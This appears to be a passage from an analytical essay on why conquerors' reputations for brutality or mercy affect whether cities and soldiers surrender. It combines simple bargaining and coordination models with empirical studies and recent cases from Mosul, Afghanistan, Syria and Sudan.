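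If the conqueror starts with at least as strong a reputation as both opponents, linking the disputes makes no difference. Otherwise, taking the disputes one at a time does not reliably remove his disadvantage, because the prospect of the second can still force him to give way at once in the first. Hiding who gave way may not help either, since news of an agreement suggests to the other opponent that the conqueror can be made to give way. The model covers bargaining over shares and leaves out massacres, so it fits a dispute over tribute or garrisons better than a final assault.

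### Three cities and one army

In all these models, each city's fate depends only on what it and the conqueror do. In practice, cities could often help one another, and a conqueror who could beat any one city might not be able to beat them all. Suppose three cities face the same army and each must decide without knowing what the others will do. If all three resist, the army eventually withdraws and each city loses 10. If any city submits, the conqueror can defeat the rest, and each city that resists loses 100. A city that submits loses 20 in tribute.

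| | Both other cities resist | At least one other city submits |
|---|---|---|
| This city resists | Loses 10 | Loses 100 |
| This city submits | Loses 20 | Loses 20 |

This game has two equilibria. If all three cities resist, each loses 10, and a city that submitted instead would lose 20. If all three submit, each loses 20, and a city that resisted alone would lose 100. The cities are better off in the equilibrium where they all resist. Because a city does better to resist when it expects the other two to resist, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, although people often describe this kind of situation as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by giving in whatever the others do.

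In a prisoner's dilemma, a city would break a promise to resist even if it were sure the others would keep theirs, but here it would keep its promise if it were confident enough that they would too. If *y* is the chance that both of the others resist, a city's average loss from resisting is 10*y* + 100(1 − *y*), which is less than the 20 it loses by submitting only if *y* is above 0.89. If the others decide independently, the city has to be about 94 per cent sure of each of them.

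With so little room for doubt, news of a massacre could make all three cities submit even if none of them learned anything new about the conqueror. A city that already knows exactly how cruel he is should still submit if it thinks the news has frightened its neighbours and its estimate of *y* falls from 0.95 to 0.85. This makes a public massacre more useful to the conqueror than a secret one, because each city knows that the others have heard about it.

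The cities do better if they can decide one after another, in public, and can't go back on their decisions. The last city will resist if it has seen the other two resist, since it then loses only 10. The first two cities can work this out, so all three resist. On these numbers, Plano Carpini's advice to Europe's rulers to unite before the Mongols arrived was sound, but it would have helped much less in a true prisoner's dilemma.

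The conqueror can break up the alliance by offering one city a lower tribute of 9. That city now does better to submit whatever the others do, because even a successful defence would cost it 10. The other two know this, and each now expects to be destroyed, a loss of 100, if it resists. They should therefore submit even if he demands 99 from each. He collects 207, compared with 60 if he had asked each city for 20 and all had agreed.

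The economist Ilya Segal analysed offers of this kind in *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (2003), which covers contracts where one person's acceptance changes what the others stand to gain or lose by refusing. Someone who can make different offers to different people may gain by treating a few generously and using their acceptance against the rest, a strategy economists call divide and conquer.

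The other two cities could try to outbid him. If they heard about the special offer, they could pay the first city 2 to stay in the alliance, and it would then lose only 8 by resisting. But he expects 198 from them if the alliance breaks, while they would save only 178 between them by holding it together. He can therefore always outbid them, by lowering the first city's tribute further or even paying it to submit.

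Distrust of the conqueror may save the alliance. Once the other two cities have submitted, the first has no allies left, and he can break his agreement with it. Suppose the first city would lose 100 if he did, compared with 9 if he kept his word and 10 if all three cities resisted together. If it is sure that its allies would hold firm, it should accept his offer only if 9*q* + 100(1 − *q*) is less than 10, where *q* is the chance that he keeps his word. That requires *q* to be about 0.99. If it thinks there is only an even chance that its allies will hold firm, it would lose 55 on average by resisting, so it should accept if *q* is above about 0.49. A conqueror with a doubtful reputation will therefore find it very hard to split an alliance unless its members already suspect one another. Jebe and Sübetei succeeded in splitting the alliance between the Kipchaks and the Alans.

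## What the data say about brutality, mercy and surrender

In the reputation models, a conqueror is one person who carries out his own threats and keeps his own promises. Real conquerors depended on officers and soldiers, who often had their own plans for a captured city. Smith and Gray focus on this problem in *Enemy Through the Gates* (2025), a statistical study of cities captured in Europe and Asia between AD 1 and 1799. They ask why some conquerors stripped or wrecked a city while others kept it intact and taxed it.

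### Rulers who could not hold back their horsemen

The economist Mancur Olson distinguished roving bandits, who take everything and move on, from stationary bandits, who stay and take a share every year. If he is right, peoples on the move should be the most destructive conquerors.

Smith and Gray distinguish the mobility of a ruler and his people from the mobility of their army. The Visigoths migrated across the Roman Empire but fought mostly on foot. The Ottoman sultans had a fixed capital after 1453 but still relied on cavalry. They find that the army's mobility reliably predicts plunder, but the mobility of the ruler and his people does not.

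*Barbarians Through the Gate* (2024), an earlier draft that stops at 1500, lists 820 captures and uses 357 of them in its fullest comparison. Highly mobile armies, such as steppe cavalry and Viking fleets, were about 27 percentage points more likely than others to cause large-scale destruction in a captured city, after allowing for region, century, terrain and distance from home. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 13 to 41 points.

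The draft's evidence on plunder is weaker. Mobile armies were 26 percentage points more likely to plunder when Smith and Gray included cases where the sources only imply it. The gap shrank to 9 points, and could have been chance, when they required an explicit statement.

Their explanation is a principal–agent problem, in which someone has to act through people he cannot fully control. A cavalry officer whose ruler forbids looting can ride off with his men to plunder on his own, or join a rival who allows it. An infantry officer is less dangerous alone and easier to catch. If enough horsemen leave, the ruler has to allow looting or lose his army. Tughril, who founded the Seljuk Empire in the eleventh century, wanted cities he could tax, but his followers claimed a right to loot them. Attila the Hun invaded Italy in 452, the year after a defeat in Gaul, partly because he needed a victory and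 plunder to keep his followers.

A ruler's promise to spare a city therefore protects it only if his officers obey him. Suppose a city thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the ruler means his promise, and a 0.6 chance that his officers will obey him if he does. Its chance of being safe after surrendering is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. In the first calculation of one city's decision, a city with an even chance of holding out needed at least a 0.625 chance of safety to surrender, so such a city should fight this ruler even though it believes he is sincere.

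The figures show which armies destroyed cities, but not whether officers disobeyed orders. Rulers with mobile armies may have ordered the destruction themselves. The Mongols were as mobile as any army in history, yet Juvaini describes their soldiers guarding rich captives at Bukhara on command and killing by quota elsewhere, which looks more like obedience. The sources are also uneven. About 46 per cent of the captures in the draft are in Europe and only 7 per cent in East Asia, and many accounts of nomad attacks come from the people the nomads attacked.

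The main gap in the data on the two-part offer is that no variable in the draft records whether a city surrendered. This could completely change what the result means. If every army spared all the cities that submitted and destroyed 60 per cent of those that resisted, differences in resistance alone could produce different rates of destruction. With 75 per cent of cities resisting horsemen and 30 per cent resisting foot soldiers, horsemen would destroy 45 per cent of the cities they captured and foot soldiers 18 per cent. The difference would be 27 points, even though both armies treated submission and resistance in the same way.

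The captures also come from a dataset of battles, so cities that surrendered without a fight are less likely to appear. The study is good evidence that some kinds of army were more destructive than others, but it doesn't test whether conquerors spared those who submitted.

### One surrender after another

In *Until the Bitter End?*, Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) studied surrender directly, though among soldiers in modern wars. They asked why troops from the same army, facing the same enemy, surrender in large numbers in one battle and fight on in another. They gathered data on 597 battles from 82 conflicts between states, from 1939 to 2011, and recorded how many prisoners each army lost to each opponent.

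They argue that a soldier's choice to fight or surrender depends on what he expects his comrades to do, much as each of the three cities could hold out only if the others did. News that other units have surrendered makes him doubt that the men beside him will keep fighting, so one surrender makes the next more likely.

The data fit this prediction. When recent surrenders in an army were higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies), surrenders in its next battle were higher by 0.27 of a standard deviation. Lehmann and Zhukov measured surrenders on a logarithmic scale so that a few enormous battles would not dominate the results. To illustrate the effect, they simulated an average summer battle for the Soviet army in the Second World War. Their model predicts about 69,000 prisoners with no recent surrenders, and about 297,000 after 300,000 recent surrenders, roughly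 the number at Smolensk in 1941.

Lehmann and Zhukov discuss ten other explanations and test those they can measure. After they accounted for earlier surrenders and the size of the battle, national power, democracy and conscription explained almost none of the difference in surrender between battles. Attackers surrendered less often than defenders. Troops surrendered more if generals on their side had recently surrendered, perhaps because they no longer expected anyone to punish them. Lehmann and Zhukov could not measure discipline or ideology directly, so they compared battles within the same war and the same country's army, where these change slowly.

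The most important rival explanation is that soldiers surrender because they are losing. To test this, Lehmann and Zhukov repeated the analysis, replacing earlier surrenders with earlier deaths and injuries, and with the ratio of enemy to friendly losses. None of these predicted later surrenders. The published version (2018) reaches the same main conclusion, that surrender is contagious.

However, casualty ratios are a narrow measure of who is winning. An army that is good at encirclement can capture hundreds of thousands of men without first killing most of the enemy force, and may do so several times in one summer. Its opponents would then surrender in one battle after another even if none of them had heard about the previous one.

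### Contagion or reputation

A run of surrenders could also come from the victor's reputation. Soldiers who hear that earlier prisoners are alive and fed regularly may surrender because they trust the enemy, whatever they think of their comrades. Contagion and a reputation for mercy both predict that more surrenders will follow the first, but they differ when the enemy kills prisoners. News that another unit was killed after surrendering should still weaken a soldier's confidence in his comrades, yet make him much less willing to surrender himself.

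Lehmann and Zhukov found that surrenders by other countries' armies to the same enemy predicted surrender almost as strongly as surrenders in a soldier's own army did (0.24 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.27). A French soldier can learn little from a Belgian surrender about whether the French will fight, but he may learn a good deal about the Germans. Lehmann and Zhukov think soldiers learn from anyone who has been in a similar position. The result would also make sense if they were learning about the enemy's strength or treatment of prisoners.

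The other result concerns the Geneva Conventions, which set rules for the treatment of prisoners. An opponent's ratification did not by itself make a clear difference to surrender. But earlier surrenders led to more surrenders only when the opponent had ratified. In the other cases, about 30 per cent of the total, they had no discernible effect. Soldiers seem to have followed others into captivity only when they had some reason to think they would survive it, which supports the half of the two-part offer that promises to spare those who submit.

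But treaty membership is a poor measure of how soldiers expected to be treated if they surrendered. Germany had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war and the Soviet Union had not. The data therefore probably count the vast Soviet surrenders of 1941 as surrenders to a country that had promised good treatment, although Germany let millions of Soviet prisoners die. A better test would use the death rates of earlier prisoners and evidence of what soldiers had heard about those prisoners.

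### Which enemy to surrender to

German soldiers at the end of the Second World War faced enemies with very different reputations. In April 1945 more than 300,000 surrendered to the Americans in the Ruhr, the industrial region of western Germany. In the first days of May, many units that had been fighting the Red Army marched west to surrender to the Americans or the British. Admiral Dönitz, Hitler's successor, delayed a general surrender so that more could do the same.

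German soldiers had good reason to fear Soviet captivity. Estimates of how many died in it range from about 360,000 to a million, out of roughly three million prisoners. Germans held by the Americans and British died at a far lower rate.

Simply comparing the two fronts would exaggerate the effect of expected treatment on surrender. German soldiers in the east were also trying to hold the line while civilians escaped, and they knew what German forces had done in the Soviet Union. The march west is better evidence because the war was lost either way and the same men were choosing between captors. It shows that expected treatment strongly affected whom they surrendered to, but it is weaker evidence of when they would have stopped fighting if the Red Army had been their only enemy.

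Germany captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and about two million of them were dead by early 1942, many from hunger and cold. Far fewer Soviet soldiers surrendered from 1943 on. News of the camps probably made them more determined to fight, which would be a clear case of brutality backfiring. But the Red Army was also winning by then, and that may explain part of the drop.

Stalin had meanwhile made surrender more dangerous for his own soldiers. In Order No. 270, which Lehmann and Zhukov quote, he called those who surrendered "malicious deserters" and allowed the authorities to arrest their families. Pompey had similarly threatened senators who stayed in Rome. A conqueror who promises to spare people who surrender can't easily protect them, or their families, from their own government.

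### Bombs on Vietnamese hamlets

Most statistical work on brutality is about guerrilla wars, in which armies attack places where civilians and fighters live together. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) studied whether American bombing in South Vietnam weakened or strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas. They used bombing records and American officers' ratings of more than 10,000 hamlets on a five-point scale from full government control to full Viet Cong control.

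Pilots mostly bombed places the Viet Cong already held, so a simple comparison would mislead. Kocher and colleagues instead compared hamlets that had the same rating in July 1969. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how many had moved towards the government by December.

| Control in July 1969 | Moved towards government, not bombed in September | Moved towards government, bombed in September |
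|---|---|---|
| Moderate government control | 12% | 1% |
| Contested | 29% | 23% |
| Moderate Viet Cong control | 50% | 39% |
| Full Viet Cong control | 49% | 26% |

Most hamlets kept the same rating over these months, while about 26 per cent moved towards the government and 17 per cent towards the Viet Cong. Hamlets near the bombing were less likely to move towards the government than others that started with the same rating. The gap could be due to chance for the contested hamlets alone, but the pattern is the same in every row. The pattern also held when Kocher and colleagues allowed for the strength of each side in the surrounding district, and when they matched each bombed hamlet with similar ones that pilots had not bombed.

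The researchers admit that they have no data on ground troops. If soldiers were fighting around the bombed hamlets, they may have caused some of the damage to the government's position. The study also covers only six months of a long war.

Dell and Querubin instead compared hamlets whose security scores fell just on either side of a rounding threshold. The American military used an algorithm to help choose targets, and it rounded each hamlet's score to a whole grade, so two nearly identical hamlets could get different grades and therefore different amounts of bombing. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Which side of the threshold a hamlet fell on was close to accidental, so it is hard to argue that the bombed hamlets were already heading towards the Viet Cong.

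They also compared neighbouring areas on either side of a military boundary. On one side the US Army relied on firepower, while on the other the Marines put troops in villages and paid for development projects. The Army's approach seems to have led to more insurgent attacks and worse opinions of the United States, although the two areas may have differed in other ways.

### Why obedience did not bring safety

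Kocher and colleagues explain the backfire by distinguishing selective from indiscriminate violence. Selective violence falls on people suspected of helping the enemy, so a person can lower his risk by staying out of the war. Indiscriminate violence falls on everyone in a place. If bombing gives every villager a 5 per cent chance of dying whether or not he helps the guerrillas, staying neutral makes him no safer, and the guerrillas may be able to offer him a tunnel, a warning or a gun.

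American leaflets tried to offer safety in return for obedience. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reproduces one that told people not to live near the Viet Cong, attend their meetings or work for them, and to ask the Viet Cong to leave the village. But asking would not make an armed organisation leave, and pilots could not tell which houses belonged to people who had complied.

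A walled city could more easily accept an offer of mercy because its leaders could open the gates on everyone's behalf, and the army outside could see that they had done so. Violence against a whole village can also lead to submission if the villagers can act together. In Guatemala, villagers who faced army reprisals formed patrols against the guerrillas, partly as a visible sign of loyalty to the army, but they still had to trust the army to spare them.

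### Shells on Chechen villages

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found the opposite of the Vietnam studies. He examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on towns and villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. He paired each shelled village with a similar unshelled one and counted insurgent attacks in both during the 90 days before and after the strike.

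The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Lyall attributes the difference, about 24 per cent of the earlier level, to the shelling. Insurgents attacked less often after strikes that killed or wounded people, whereas they should have attacked more often if revenge was driving the war.

The comparison depends on the shelling being close to random, and Lyall argues that it was. One Russian base, which fired 71 per cent of the strikes, followed a doctrine of shelling at irregular times to disrupt insurgents' movements. He blames most of the rest on accidents and drunken soldiers. A writer at the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubted that such a pattern could be truly random and described the paper as an analysis "in search of a theory".

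Lyall suggests that shelling turned villagers against the insurgents, who could not protect them and whose presence seemed to attract fire. Kocher and colleagues think this may be why Chechnya differed from Vietnam. Chechen fighters mostly belonged to small village groups whose neighbours could pressure them, whereas the Viet Cong had a national organisation and support from North Vietnam.

This explanation does not fit well with random shelling. If the Russians fired without regard to what a village had done, driving out the insurgents would not have made it any safer, though villagers may have believed it would. Or the shelling may simply have made it harder for fighters to move around, which was its official purpose. In that case it worked as brute force, in Schelling's sense, and Lyall's result is not evidence that people were responding to an offer.

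The two studies also measured different things. A fall in attacks could mean that insurgents are weak, or that they control a village so completely that they have nobody left to attack. Insurgents might also have moved their attacks elsewhere or delayed them beyond 90 days. Lyall thinks they moved little because most groups fought close to home.

The evidence that brutality backfired in Vietnam is stronger than the evidence that it suppressed resistance in Chechnya, because two methods of comparison agree on Vietnam and the outcome measured there, control of territory, is closer to what both sides wanted. But neither army offered civilians a dependable way to be safe, so these studies test terror without a believable promise of mercy. A conqueror who reliably spared the villages that submitted might have got a different result.

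### Whether past conduct matters at all

Some political scientists doubt that governments pay much attention to what an opponent did in earlier crises. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied how European leaders explained one another's behaviour in three crises between 1905 and 1911. He argued that people attribute an opponent's behaviour to character when they dislike the behaviour and to circumstances when they welcome it. A government whose enemy backs down therefore concludes that circumstances forced the enemy to, and does not expect it to back down again.

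In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press looked at what leaders said in private about their opponents' threats before the Second World War and during the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they mainly discussed their opponents' military power and what their opponents had at stake. The Soviet leader Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but Western leaders kept taking his threats seriously.

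Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that studies of crises miss the challenges that a strong reputation prevents, because no crisis occurs. Using records of military disputes between states, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than countries that had stood firm. This is better evidence on deterrence, but it can't show what leaders were thinking, and a country that backs down may also be weak in ways the data don't capture.

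All three works are about resolve, or whether a state will fight. People in a city with an army outside its walls already know that the army will fight. They can judge its strength by counting tents and siege guns, much as the leaders Press studied did. But they can't see how the conqueror will behave after he wins, and his treatment of the last city may be the best evidence available. That evidence is also more relevant than most diplomatic history. The same general may have made the same demand of a similar town a week earlier, whereas crises between states are often years apart and involve different leaders and stakes.

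Mercer's argument suggests a difficulty for a conqueror who wants people to believe both that he will spare those who submit and that he will destroy those who resist. People who hear of a massacre will blame his character and expect another, but if they hear that he spared a town, they may decide that he only needed friends at the time. Curio explained Caesar's clemency this way. Yet the Italian townspeople came to trust Caesar within weeks, so people do sometimes believe that an enemy is merciful, at least when they have little to gain by fighting him.

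## Rapid conquests in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Darfur since 2014

Caesar won the trust of the Italian towns in a few weeks, even though news travelled no faster than a horse. Soldiers in recent wars could watch a killing on their phones the day it happened, or ring a cousin whose unit had just surrendered. Fast news should help a conqueror who behaves consistently, but it should also expose any inconsistency.

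### Islamic State and Mosul, 2014

Islamic State, a Sunni jihadist group, attacked Mosul, Iraq's second city, in early June 2014 and held all of it by 10 June. Marine Corps Base Quantico puts the defenders at two army divisions, roughly 30,000 soldiers, and the attackers at a couple of thousand. The real garrison was much smaller, because many of the soldiers existed only on the payroll.

Shortly before the attack, the group had posted a 61-minute video meant to frighten Sunnis in the army and police. The journalist Hamza Hendawi, writing for the Associated Press that week, described a scene in which gunmen knock on a Sunni police major's door at night, blindfold him and behead him in his bedroom. But in the old city, gunmen told civilians they had come to help them and get rid of the army, according to FBC News' *'Islamic State': Raqqa's loss seals rapid rise and fall* (2017). Within days,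 Islamic State issued a charter for the city that let former soldiers and police repent and threatened to kill those who refused.

Hendawi's report called fear one factor in the collapse. But the officers fled first, and a soldier who sees his commander leave has a reason to run no matter who is attacking. Two weeks later, deserters quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Fear Of ISIS Drives Iraqi Soldiers Into Desertion And Hiding* described both fear and a loss of faith in their leaders, and one suspected treachery. The video probably mattered most to policemen who lived in Mosul, since the killers could find them at home.

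Islamic State broke its promise to the men who repented. In autumn 2016, as Iraqi forces advanced on Mosul, it rounded up former police and soldiers and killed hundreds of them.

It made no such offer to Shia soldiers. On 12 June 2014 its fighters killed hundreds of cadets from Camp Speicher, a base near Tikrit, and posted about 60 captioned pictures the same day. The next day Iraq's leading Shia cleric, Ali al-Sistani, called on Iraqis to take up arms, and tens of thousands volunteered. The pictures can't explain much of that response, because Mosul and Tikrit had just fallen and, as The Conversation notes, the world took months to notice and understand the massacre.

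Amerli, a town of Shia Turkmen, held out under siege from June until the end of August, when Iraqi forces, militias and American air strikes relieved it. In August Islamic State attacked the Yazidis, a religious minority around Sinjar, and gave them a choice between conversion and death. Some of them fought from the mountain above the town with very little chance of winning. The Kurdish troops assigned to protect Sinjar had withdrawn because they had somewhere safe to go.

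Sunnis in the town of Haditha also resisted, and it never fell, although most of its people could in theory have submitted. Its leading tribe had fought Islamic State's predecessor years earlier and expected revenge. A group's history with the attackers could therefore rule out surrender just as its religion could.

### The Taliban's surrender deals, 2020 to 2021

The Taliban, an Islamist movement that had ruled most of Afghanistan until 2001, relied much more on the promise to spare those who submitted. They began making deals with low-ranking officials in rural villages in early 2020, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald. Afghan officials often called these deals ceasefires, but Taliban leaders were offering money in exchange for weapons. The United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw its troops.

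In early May 2021 Taliban fighters surrounded seven outposts in the eastern province of Laghman and sent village elders to tell the men inside to surrender or die. Some of the police had gone five months without pay. All seven outposts had surrendered by mid-May. The Trumpet's *A wave of Afghan surrenders to the Taliban picks up speed*, which reprints a New York Times report, says that at least 120 men handed over their weapons and went safely to the government-held provincial centre. Anyone there could now see that the Taliban had let them live.

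Caesar had released officers who went straight back to fighting him. The Taliban tried to stop the men they released from doing the same. They filmed them promising not to rejoin government forces, wrote down their phone numbers and relatives' names, and threatened to kill anyone who broke the promise. The Irish Times' *Taliban force growing number of Afghanistan forces to surrender* describes a district police chief, Imam Shah Zafari, who received more than ten calls before he gave up his post. The Taliban drove him home to Kabul, and one of them rang with the unusual assurance that they could get him released if the government jailed him.

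The first provincial capital fell on 6 August and Kabul on 15 August. The journalist Yaroslav Trofimov reported that the governor of Ghazni, south of Kabul, surrendered the city in return for safe passage and gave his Taliban successor flowers. Taliban fighters escorted his convoy to the provincial border, and the government arrested him on the other side.

The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Afghanistan's conflict in 2021 (2)* stresses how much violence and menace accompanied these negotiations. The promise also had exceptions. In June, Taliban fighters in the northern province of Faryab shot a group of Afghan commandos who had come out to surrender, and a video of the killing appeared in July. Ordinary units kept surrendering, perhaps because they thought the Taliban hated commandos more than policemen.

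Most garrisons also expected to lose. *20 Years of Defense, Erased by the Taliban in a Few Months*, a New York Times timeline, says besieged troops began abandoning bases in large numbers in June, once they realised the government's promised reinforcements were not coming. Hunger, missing pay and the American departure explain why troops stopped fighting better than they explain why so many walked out and gave their weapons to the Taliban, which made sense only if they thought they would live.

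Two days after taking Kabul, the Taliban announced a general amnesty. Over the next two years, the UN mission in Afghanistan found credible reports that they had killed 218 former officials and members of the armed forces. It also recorded 14 disappearances, more than 144 cases of torture or ill-treatment and 424 arbitrary arrests, according to UN News' *Afghanistan’s Taliban responsible for revenge killings, torture of former officials* (2023). If the amnesty covered roughly 200,000 people, which is a guess, about one in 900 of them was recorded as killed. The true number of killings is probably higher, since families had good reason not to report them.

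Almost half of the killings of former Afghan officials and security forces took place in the first four months of Taliban rule, and 70 took place in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Over 200 former Afghan officials and security forces killed under Taliban* (2023). EUAA's *Records of extrajudicial killings and other abuse* reports that the Afghan rights group Rawadari counted 55 in the first half of 2023, 51 in the first half of 2024 and 20 in the first half of 2025. It also cites Rawadari's warning that the drop may only mean that information was harder to get.

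Records suggest an early burst of revenge after the Taliban took power, followed by fewer killings. Based on the last-target problem, we would expect a growing purge, because by September 2021 the Taliban had almost nobody left to persuade to surrender. But they still had reasons to restrain their men, since they needed clerks and engineers from the old government and wanted foreign recognition.

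### Syria's eleven days and the coast, 2024 to 2025

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that had once been al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, led a rebel advance out of the north-western province of Idlib on 27 November 2024. The rebels took most of Aleppo within three days and Hama on 5 December. They entered Damascus on 8 December, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

Religious minorities had reason to fear the group, whose fighters had killed about twenty people in a Druze village in Idlib in 2015. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had since given Idlib's remaining Christians and Druze more protection. During the advance, HTS gave separate assurances to Christians, Kurds, Ismailis and Alawites, the sect to which Assad belonged, and told soldiers they would be safe if they left their posts. Churches in Aleppo kept holding services. After watching how HTS behaved in Aleppo for less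 than a week, leaders in Salamiyah, a largely Ismaili town near Hama, negotiated and let the rebels in without a fight.

Assad's army was in very poor condition. His conscripts earned a few dozen dollars a month at most, and he did not order a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers until 4 December. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. Many of his soldiers took off their uniforms and went home. They needed to believe only that HTS would not come looking for them, not that it would treat prisoners well. Around Hama, the army fought for several days despite the assurances.

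The new government then opened settlement centres, where former soldiers and police handed in their weapons and military papers and received temporary civilian cards. Tens of thousands of men queued at them. The card was evidence of a pardon, and the process gave the state a list of its former enemies and most of their guns.

On 6 March 2025 armed men loyal to Assad attacked security forces on the coast, where many Alawites live. Fighters from other parts of Syria came to the area and went from house to house, asking people whether they were Alawite and killing many who were. A UN commission of inquiry estimated that about 1,400 people were killed, most of them civilians. It blamed members of government forces as well as private individuals, and found no evidence that the central government had ordered the killings. A trial of suspects from both sides opened that November.

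Al-Sharaa probably meant his promise in December, since the killings damaged his government while it was trying to get foreign sanctions lifted. But he had absorbed dozens of armed factions he did not fully control, so the safety of the people he had promised to protect depended on commanders who had made no such promise. In March, Alawites who had handed in their rifles at settlement centres were worse off than those who had hidden them.

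The Druze of Suwayda, in the south, had kept their militias and heavy weapons. In July 2025 government forces entered the province during fighting between Druze and Bedouin, and some of them executed Druze civilians. The government forces withdrew after Israeli air strikes. The Druze militias then refused to disarm and still ran the city at the end of the year. They had distrusted al-Sharaa even before the coastal massacres, but afterwards they could cite the killing of a minority that had disarmed.

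### El Fasher, October 2025

In April 2023 war broke out between the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of Arab militias in Darfur, in western Sudan. By November the RSF had taken four of Darfur's five state capitals. In and around one of them, El Geneina, RSF fighters and their allies had repeatedly massacred the Masalit, a non-Arab people. Most people in the fifth capital, El Fasher, were also non-Arab, above all Zaghawa.

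The RSF besieged El Fasher for about 18 months and made several offers of safety. In 2024 it promised civilians "safe passages" and protection, as VOA's *Sudan's paramilitary RSF to offer 'safe passages' out of Darfur city* reported. On 20 January 2025 it gave the city's fighters 48 hours to leave. It promised dignity and no retaliation for those who complied, according to Radar Africa's *RSF demands militants in El Fasher surrender within 48 hours*, and warned of "no leniency" afterwards, according to Darfur24.

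Few of El-Fasher's defenders could have believed the RSF's promise of safe passage. Days after another such promise, at least 14 civilians died in an attack as they fled, according to lawyers cited in Radio Generation's *Civilians killed after RSF evacuation promise near El-Fasher*. From May 2025 the RSF enclosed the city with more than 31 kilometres of earth walls and trenches. When it again invited the soldiers to leave, an opposing commander told the Sudan Tribune that the offer was "a deception".

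The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) reports that the army received orders to withdraw on 24 October and began leaving the next day, and that the RSF entered on 26 October. It describes RSF fighters killing soldiers trying to surrender. Near the airport, the fighters asked fleeing men whether they were soldiers or civilians, then killed them whatever they answered. According to a UN Human Rights Office count reported by allAfrica, RSF fighters killed over 6,000 people within three days, more than 1,600 of them on the roads out.

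Some officers may have had better terms. Insiders told Sky News, in a report carried by Roch Valley Radio, that the army had negotiated safe passage for its soldiers. Sudan War Monitor's *Thousands killed and others escape in chaotic rout of El Fasher defenders* reports conflicting accounts of whether the escaping convoys had a deal, fought their way out or slipped away at night. RSF fighters ambushed at least one convoy and filmed the dead.

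RSF fighters also filmed many executions and shared the videos. The UN mission concluded that the RSF intended to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities in whole or in part. Fighters with that aim had no reason to accept those communities' surrender, so the massacre was not a punishment for refusing to submit, even though later towns would learn from it.

### What the next towns in Sudan did

The fighting moved east to Kordofan, the region between Darfur and the capital, Khartoum. If the videos had discouraged resistance, as Cromwell hoped the massacre at Drogheda would, garrisons in Kordofan should have started to surrender.

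- **Babanusa** fought. The RSF said on 1 December 2025 that it had taken the army's headquarters there, after what Sudan Tribune's *RSF says it seized Sudan army division HQ after breaching truce* (2025) describes as three days of heavy fighting during a truce the RSF itself had declared. The army disputed the claim.
- **Heglig**, an oil field near the southern border, fell a week later when its garrison left. South Sudan's government counted 1,710 Sudanese personnel who crossed over, according to Okuj (2025), in *Over 1,700 SAF troops flee to South Sudan after Heglig fall*.
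- **Kadugli and Dilling**, both in South Kordofan, stayed in army hands under long sieges. The army reportedly reopened supply lines to Dilling in January 2026.
- **El Obeid**, a city of about half a million people, held out against the RSF's heaviest attacks in June 2026.

The soldiers from Heglig gave their weapons to the South Sudanese army, AFP's *Sudanese troops lay down arms in S. Sudan* (2025) reported. German units marched west in 1945 for a similar reason, to choose their captors. But Sudan Tribune's *RSF seizes strategic Heglig oilfield, local administration deploys protection force* (2025) cites sources who said the troops left to keep the oil installations from being destroyed, while Sudan War Monitor's *Rapid Support Forces Capture Heglig Oilfield* describes a collapse. Fear after El Fasher may have made the garrison leave sooner, but it was also isolated and close to a friendly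 border.

The National's *Besieged army-held city in Sudan endures water shortages and soaring food prices* (2026) reports that residents of El Obeid said the RSF was using the same starvation tactic as at El Fasher. An analyst said in Africanews' *In Sudan's Kordofan, a key city reels as paramilitary offensive looms* (2026) that many stayed because they could not afford to leave or did not know where to go. El Obeid had an experienced infantry division, an air base and a dangerous but open road to the east, whereas El Fasher had been cut off and short of ammunition. These differences alone could explain why El Obeid held, so its resistance does not prove that the RSF's brutality had backfired. Still, nine months of horrifying publicity had not produced a surrender.

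In late July the army drove the RSF back from the Khartoum road and retook several towns. The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, responded with a video. Abdelrheem and Sio (2026), in *RSF commander orders tactics shift after Sudanese army advances in North Kordofan*, report that he told his men to protect civilians and to stop filming their movements, because the videos gave the army intelligence. AFP's *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026) reports that he told them to consider themselves "unleashed". A garrison could hear a promise of restraint in that speech or the opposite, and would judge which to believe by what the RSF had done in El Fasher. By late November each side was making only small gains, according to Hendawi (2026), in *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin*.

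### How quickly a reputation forms and fades

The number of cases people hear about may matter more than the speed of the news. Suppose a garrison thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the attackers spare every unit that surrenders, and a 9 in 10 chance that they spare only half. It would put its chance of surviving a surrender at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. Each report of a unit that surrendered safely doubles the odds that the attackers always spare those who surrender. After two such reports, which could arrive by mobile phone in an afternoon, the estimated chance of survival rises to about 0.65, above the 0.625 that a town with an even chance of holding out needed in the first calculation.

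In this simple version, one confirmed killing of men who had surrendered would end the belief that the attackers always spare, and the chance of being spared would fall back to 0.5, however many people had surrendered safely before. Real people are less strict because they consider whom the attackers killed. Afghan policemen could disregard the shooting of commandos, but the killing of Alawites was hard for other Alawites to ignore.

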